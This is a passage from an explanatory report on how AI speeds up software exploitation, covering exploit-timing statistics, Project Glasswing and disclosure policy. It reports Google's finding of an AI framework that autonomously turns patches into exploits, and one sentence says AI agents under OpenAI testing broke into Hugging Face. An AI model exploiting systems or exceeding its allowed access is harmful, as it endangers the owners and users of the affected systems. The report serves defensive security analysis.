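| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 days to a year | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| All | 884 | 495 |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month hardly changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026 (the first two rows combined). The median fell because fewer of the listed flaws were more than a year old. Attacks had begun by the day of publication for almost a quarter of the flaws, so owners can't count on having the median 80 days to install a patch.

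If attackers are using patches faster, the increase should show up in the second row. That row lists 80 flaws for all of 2025 and 75 for half of 2026, so the rate nearly doubled. The growth in published flaws would explain about half of that increase. The increase fits Google's view that attackers are getting better at exploiting n-days, although one half-year is too short to establish a trend.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports a mean time to exploit of minus seven days. Czarniak (2026) explains in *Demystifying AI Exploits* that attackers often use a flaw a week before a patch exists. Mandiant counts from the patch's release and takes the mean, so a few zero-days that attackers used for months before a patch can outweigh many flaws exploited shortly after one.

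An invented example shows how much these choices can change the figures for the same attacks. Suppose there are five flaws, and attackers first exploit them 90 and 5 days before the patch and 3, 20 and 400 days after it. The mean is 66 days after the patch and the median is 3 days after. Leaving out the last flaw because it is too old moves the mean to 18 days before the patch. Leaving out only the two zero-days moves the median to 20 days after it.

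| Figure | Flaws counted | Clock starts at | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 days (VulnCheck) | all flaws newly listed as exploited, including old ones | publication | median |
| Minus 7 days (Mandiant) | exploited flaws, including zero-days | release of the patch | mean |
| 4 days (Google) | the BeyondTrust flaw | publication | single case |
| Just under an hour (Xiao and colleagues) | Firefox patches in a laboratory test | start of the model's work | fastest case |

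Rapid7 instead measures the time until CISA adds the flaw to its own catalogue, which depends on the agency's staff as well as on the attackers. VulnCheck saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws using decoy machines it runs, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

Mandiant's mean is a poor measure of how AI affects attacks on patched flaws. If AI let attackers exploit many more flaws two days after the patch, each would count as plus two and pull the mean up from minus seven days towards zero. Attacks would appear to be slowing down even though n-days had become more dangerous. A better measure would be the share of all newly patched flaws that attackers exploit within, say, a week, counted the same way every year.

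### AI-written exploits in real attacks

On 11 May 2026 Google announced the first case it knew of in which an attacker had a zero-day exploit probably developed with AI's help. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) describes several prominent criminal groups working together. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web.

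The attackers planned to use it on a large scale. Google said in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that its discovery of the plan may have prevented this. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the attackers' own mistakes probably also hindered them. Google told the software's maker, which released a patch.

The evidence that AI was involved came from the exploit's code, which was written in a textbook style and included a severity score that did not exist, as language models tend to invent such details. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that it discovered the flaw, although Google had high confidence in both. Looking for such traces also works only against careless attackers, since anyone could delete them.

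AI has also produced many bad exploits. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025 and linked much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which did not work or was misleading. Defenders who decide what to patch by checking whether an exploit exists now also have to check whether it works. Broken exploits waste attackers' time too, but attackers can move on to another one.

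More seriously, Google reported in November that it had found a tool that turns security patches into exploits with no human involved (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers had already used it, and that both government-backed groups and criminals were adopting systems of several AI agents. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google found the tool on an attacker's server, where it was watching popular web applications for updates and launching the attacks by itself.

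This is close to what Xiao and colleagues had shown in the laboratory five months earlier. It matters more than the case in May because the attackers needed no new flaw, only patches that owners were slow to install. In *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which also promotes its AI security service, Google told customers that "the era of autonomous attacks" had arrived. One tool in real use proves that such attacks are possible, but the number of machines it took over would better show how much has changed.

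In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so not every AI-run attack on a real company came from criminals.

No AI-driven exploit worm is known to have spread outside a laboratory by early December 2026. Google's November tool attacked from the attackers' server, and no account of it suggests that it copied itself to its victims. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm of the spring did copy itself, but it used stolen login details instead of an exploit. A worm as fast as Slammer would disrupt networks within minutes and be hard to miss, but a slow one that captured a few thousand home routers could go unnoticed for much longer. The absence of reports is therefore strong evidence only against large, disruptive worms.

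### What Project Glasswing found and what people fixed

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It gave the partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software free use of Mythos Preview, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

In May Anthropic said its model had made 23,019 findings. It also opened a public ledger with 1,611 entries, each of which commits the company to a finding without revealing the details. When Garrity wrote his report, he could trace only 126 of the findings to published vulnerabilities, one of which attackers had exploited. The ledger had not grown since it opened.

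Garrity took this as a sign that people had overestimated the danger, but the figures support a narrower conclusion. The count of 126 understates what the model found, because a finding may be a duplicate, a harmless bug or a false alarm, and a maker may fix a real flaw without registering it. It better measures how much of the work had reached the public as patches that owners could identify and install. Attackers exploited one of the 126 flaws, which is little evidence of whether the project protected anyone, because at the general rate they would have exploited one or two anyway.

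Human labour accounts for much of the delay. If an expert needed one day to check and report each of the 23,019 findings, the work would take about 92 years of working time and cost $19 million, at the $840 a day that RAND's figures imply. Anthropic's $4 million in donations would cover about a fifth of that, with nothing left for writing patches. Volunteers who maintain a free library in their spare time can't pay engineers to do this work, as large partners such as Microsoft can.

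More than 150 findings had also passed the deadline in Anthropic's own disclosure policy without being published, and Garrity criticised the company for this. A deadline puts pressure on makers only if the finder sticks to it. Yet publishing 150 unpatched flaws would give attackers a list of targets, and the delay may have been due more to overwork than to laziness among maintainers. CERT set its 45-day rule in 2000 on the assumption that a maker received a few reports at a time.

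Owners also have many more flaws to deal with. The number of newly published flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and Greig cites a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. Zero Day Clock warns that part of the increase is due to changes in record-keeping, because more organisations can now register flaws, but someone still has to decide which flaws matter.

A company that uses software affected by 1% of the flaws published in August would have 107 to deal with that month. If attackers exploit one in 431, the company will meet an exploited flaw about once every four months. Six groups of attackers were using the BeyondTrust flaw within a week, so waiting to see which flaws are exploited is risky, though it remains tempting, as it was for the administrators Rescorla studied in 2002.

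Severity scores are only a partial guide to which flaws to patch first. According to Zero Day Clock, attackers exploited 270 of every 10,000 flaws rated "critical", the top rating, within 90 days, compared with 92 of every 10,000 in the next category. But the lower categories contain many more flaws, so a company that patched only the critical ones would have left open 61% of the flaws that attackers exploited.

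Owners have not finished fixing old flaws either. In the first week of September 2026, decoy machines on the Internet were still receiving attacks on flaws published in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Automated attempts take almost no effort, so even a few neglected machines can make them worthwhile. The decoys have recorded attacks on only about a quarter of the flaws in the catalogues, and on just 2% of those in operating systems, so they are better evidence that old attacks continue than that any new attack is not happening.

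### Disclosure when a rumour is enough

Coordinated disclosure depends on an embargo, a period in which the finder of a flaw and the software's maker keep it secret. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, reported that he could direct his own AI agents to a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could therefore have exploited it well before the public patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him and the programmer Simon Willison, who thought such speed was incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes.

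Attackers have studied patches to learn how to exploit the flaws they fix since at least 2003. Madhavapeddy's case was different because there was no patch to study, only a rumour. A rumour narrows the search from a whole program to one part of it, which saves a model many failed attempts. Even the vague warnings that CERT issued in the early 1990s could be enough to narrow the search this way.

Madhavapeddy described one case, and he is an expert who could recognise a correct answer. The risk is greatest for open-source software, where anyone can read the code and often its developers' discussions. An attacker can do less with a rumour about a Windows flaw, since Microsoft keeps most of its source code private. Embargoes are also hardest to keep for open-source projects, because many separate distributors need to prepare the patch at the same time.

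A reader commenting on Schneier's post summarised Madhavapeddy's proposals. Projects could develop security fixes in private and release new versions continuously, so that a security patch does not stand out. Large network companies could also block attacks on a flaw before every owner has installed the patch. Developing fixes in private would reduce the openness that lets outsiders check the code. Continuous releases would help owners who update automatically but would burden those who test each version before installing it.

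Withholding exploits, as Culp wanted in 2001, gives less protection if a model can write one from a patch or a rumour. Disclosure rules would then protect users more by shortening the time between the first mention of a flaw and the installation of the fix than by keeping the details secret.

### Access to models and government rules

Anthropic tried to gain time by restricting who could use Mythos Preview. In April it said it did not plan to make that model generally available, but hoped to release similar ones once it had safeguards to detect and block dangerous requests. By 6 October it had a more permanent arrangement, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. These include its strongest models, with fewer requests blocked. Members of Project Glasswing move to the Specialized Access level.

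The restriction left out many maintainers of the software that large companies rely on. According to the same reader of Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy complained that small "mom and pop" maintainers couldn't use the best models, and asked for access for the OCaml team. In the meantime he was using an ordinary Claude model and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. Attackers can use DeepSeek too, so limiting the strongest models cannot stop them from following up a rumour.

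Governments have mostly responded by asking for faster patching. CISA issued a directive that recommends installing a patch in as little as three days in some cases, such as when attackers are already exploiting the flaw or can easily automate the attack. Another directive covers devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, that their makers no longer support. Google found that 14% of the flaws exploited in 2026 were in edge and security devices.

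Three days is a sensible target for patching a flaw like BeyondTrust's, which attackers were using by the fourth day. Ordinary practice is much slower, if Healey's average of 243 days is roughly right. A government can order its own agencies to patch faster, but it has less power over small firms, and a deadline doesn't help the owner of a device that nobody makes patches for.

### Which measures have moved

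The clearest change is that the number of published flaws doubled between January and August. Exploited zero-days have risen too. Google counted 90 in 2025 and had recorded about 88 by the end of August 2026. At that rate the year's total would be around 130, well above Google's 2023 record of 100. Much of the increase came in August alone, so the final total could be lower or much higher.

Attackers now also target AI products, which few companies used three years earlier. VulnCheck listed 28 exploited flaws in such software in six months, many of them in tools for building AI agents, which often hold passwords for other systems. Google had confirmed only a handful of attacks on AI software and had not seen a zero-day used against it. The lists again differ in what they include.

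The number of exploited flaws has changed much less for the best-protected software. Zero Day Clock combines several catalogues of exploited flaws and sorts the flaws by type of product. Operating systems had 6.9 newly listed flaws a month in 2021 and 7.3 in 2026, while the monthly number for website software and its add-ons rose from 6.1 to 25.8. Browsers had only 12 in total in the first eight months of 2026.

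Ptacek expected roughly this pattern, with neglected products suffering before phones and browsers. AI is not the only explanation, because WordPress security companies began registering many more flaws in 2024, which would have raised the count even if attacks had not increased. When VulnCheck last counted, attackers were still using about 200 flaws per half-year in the first month after publication. That figure depends less on old attacks coming to light. The tool that Google reported in November appeared too late to affect it.
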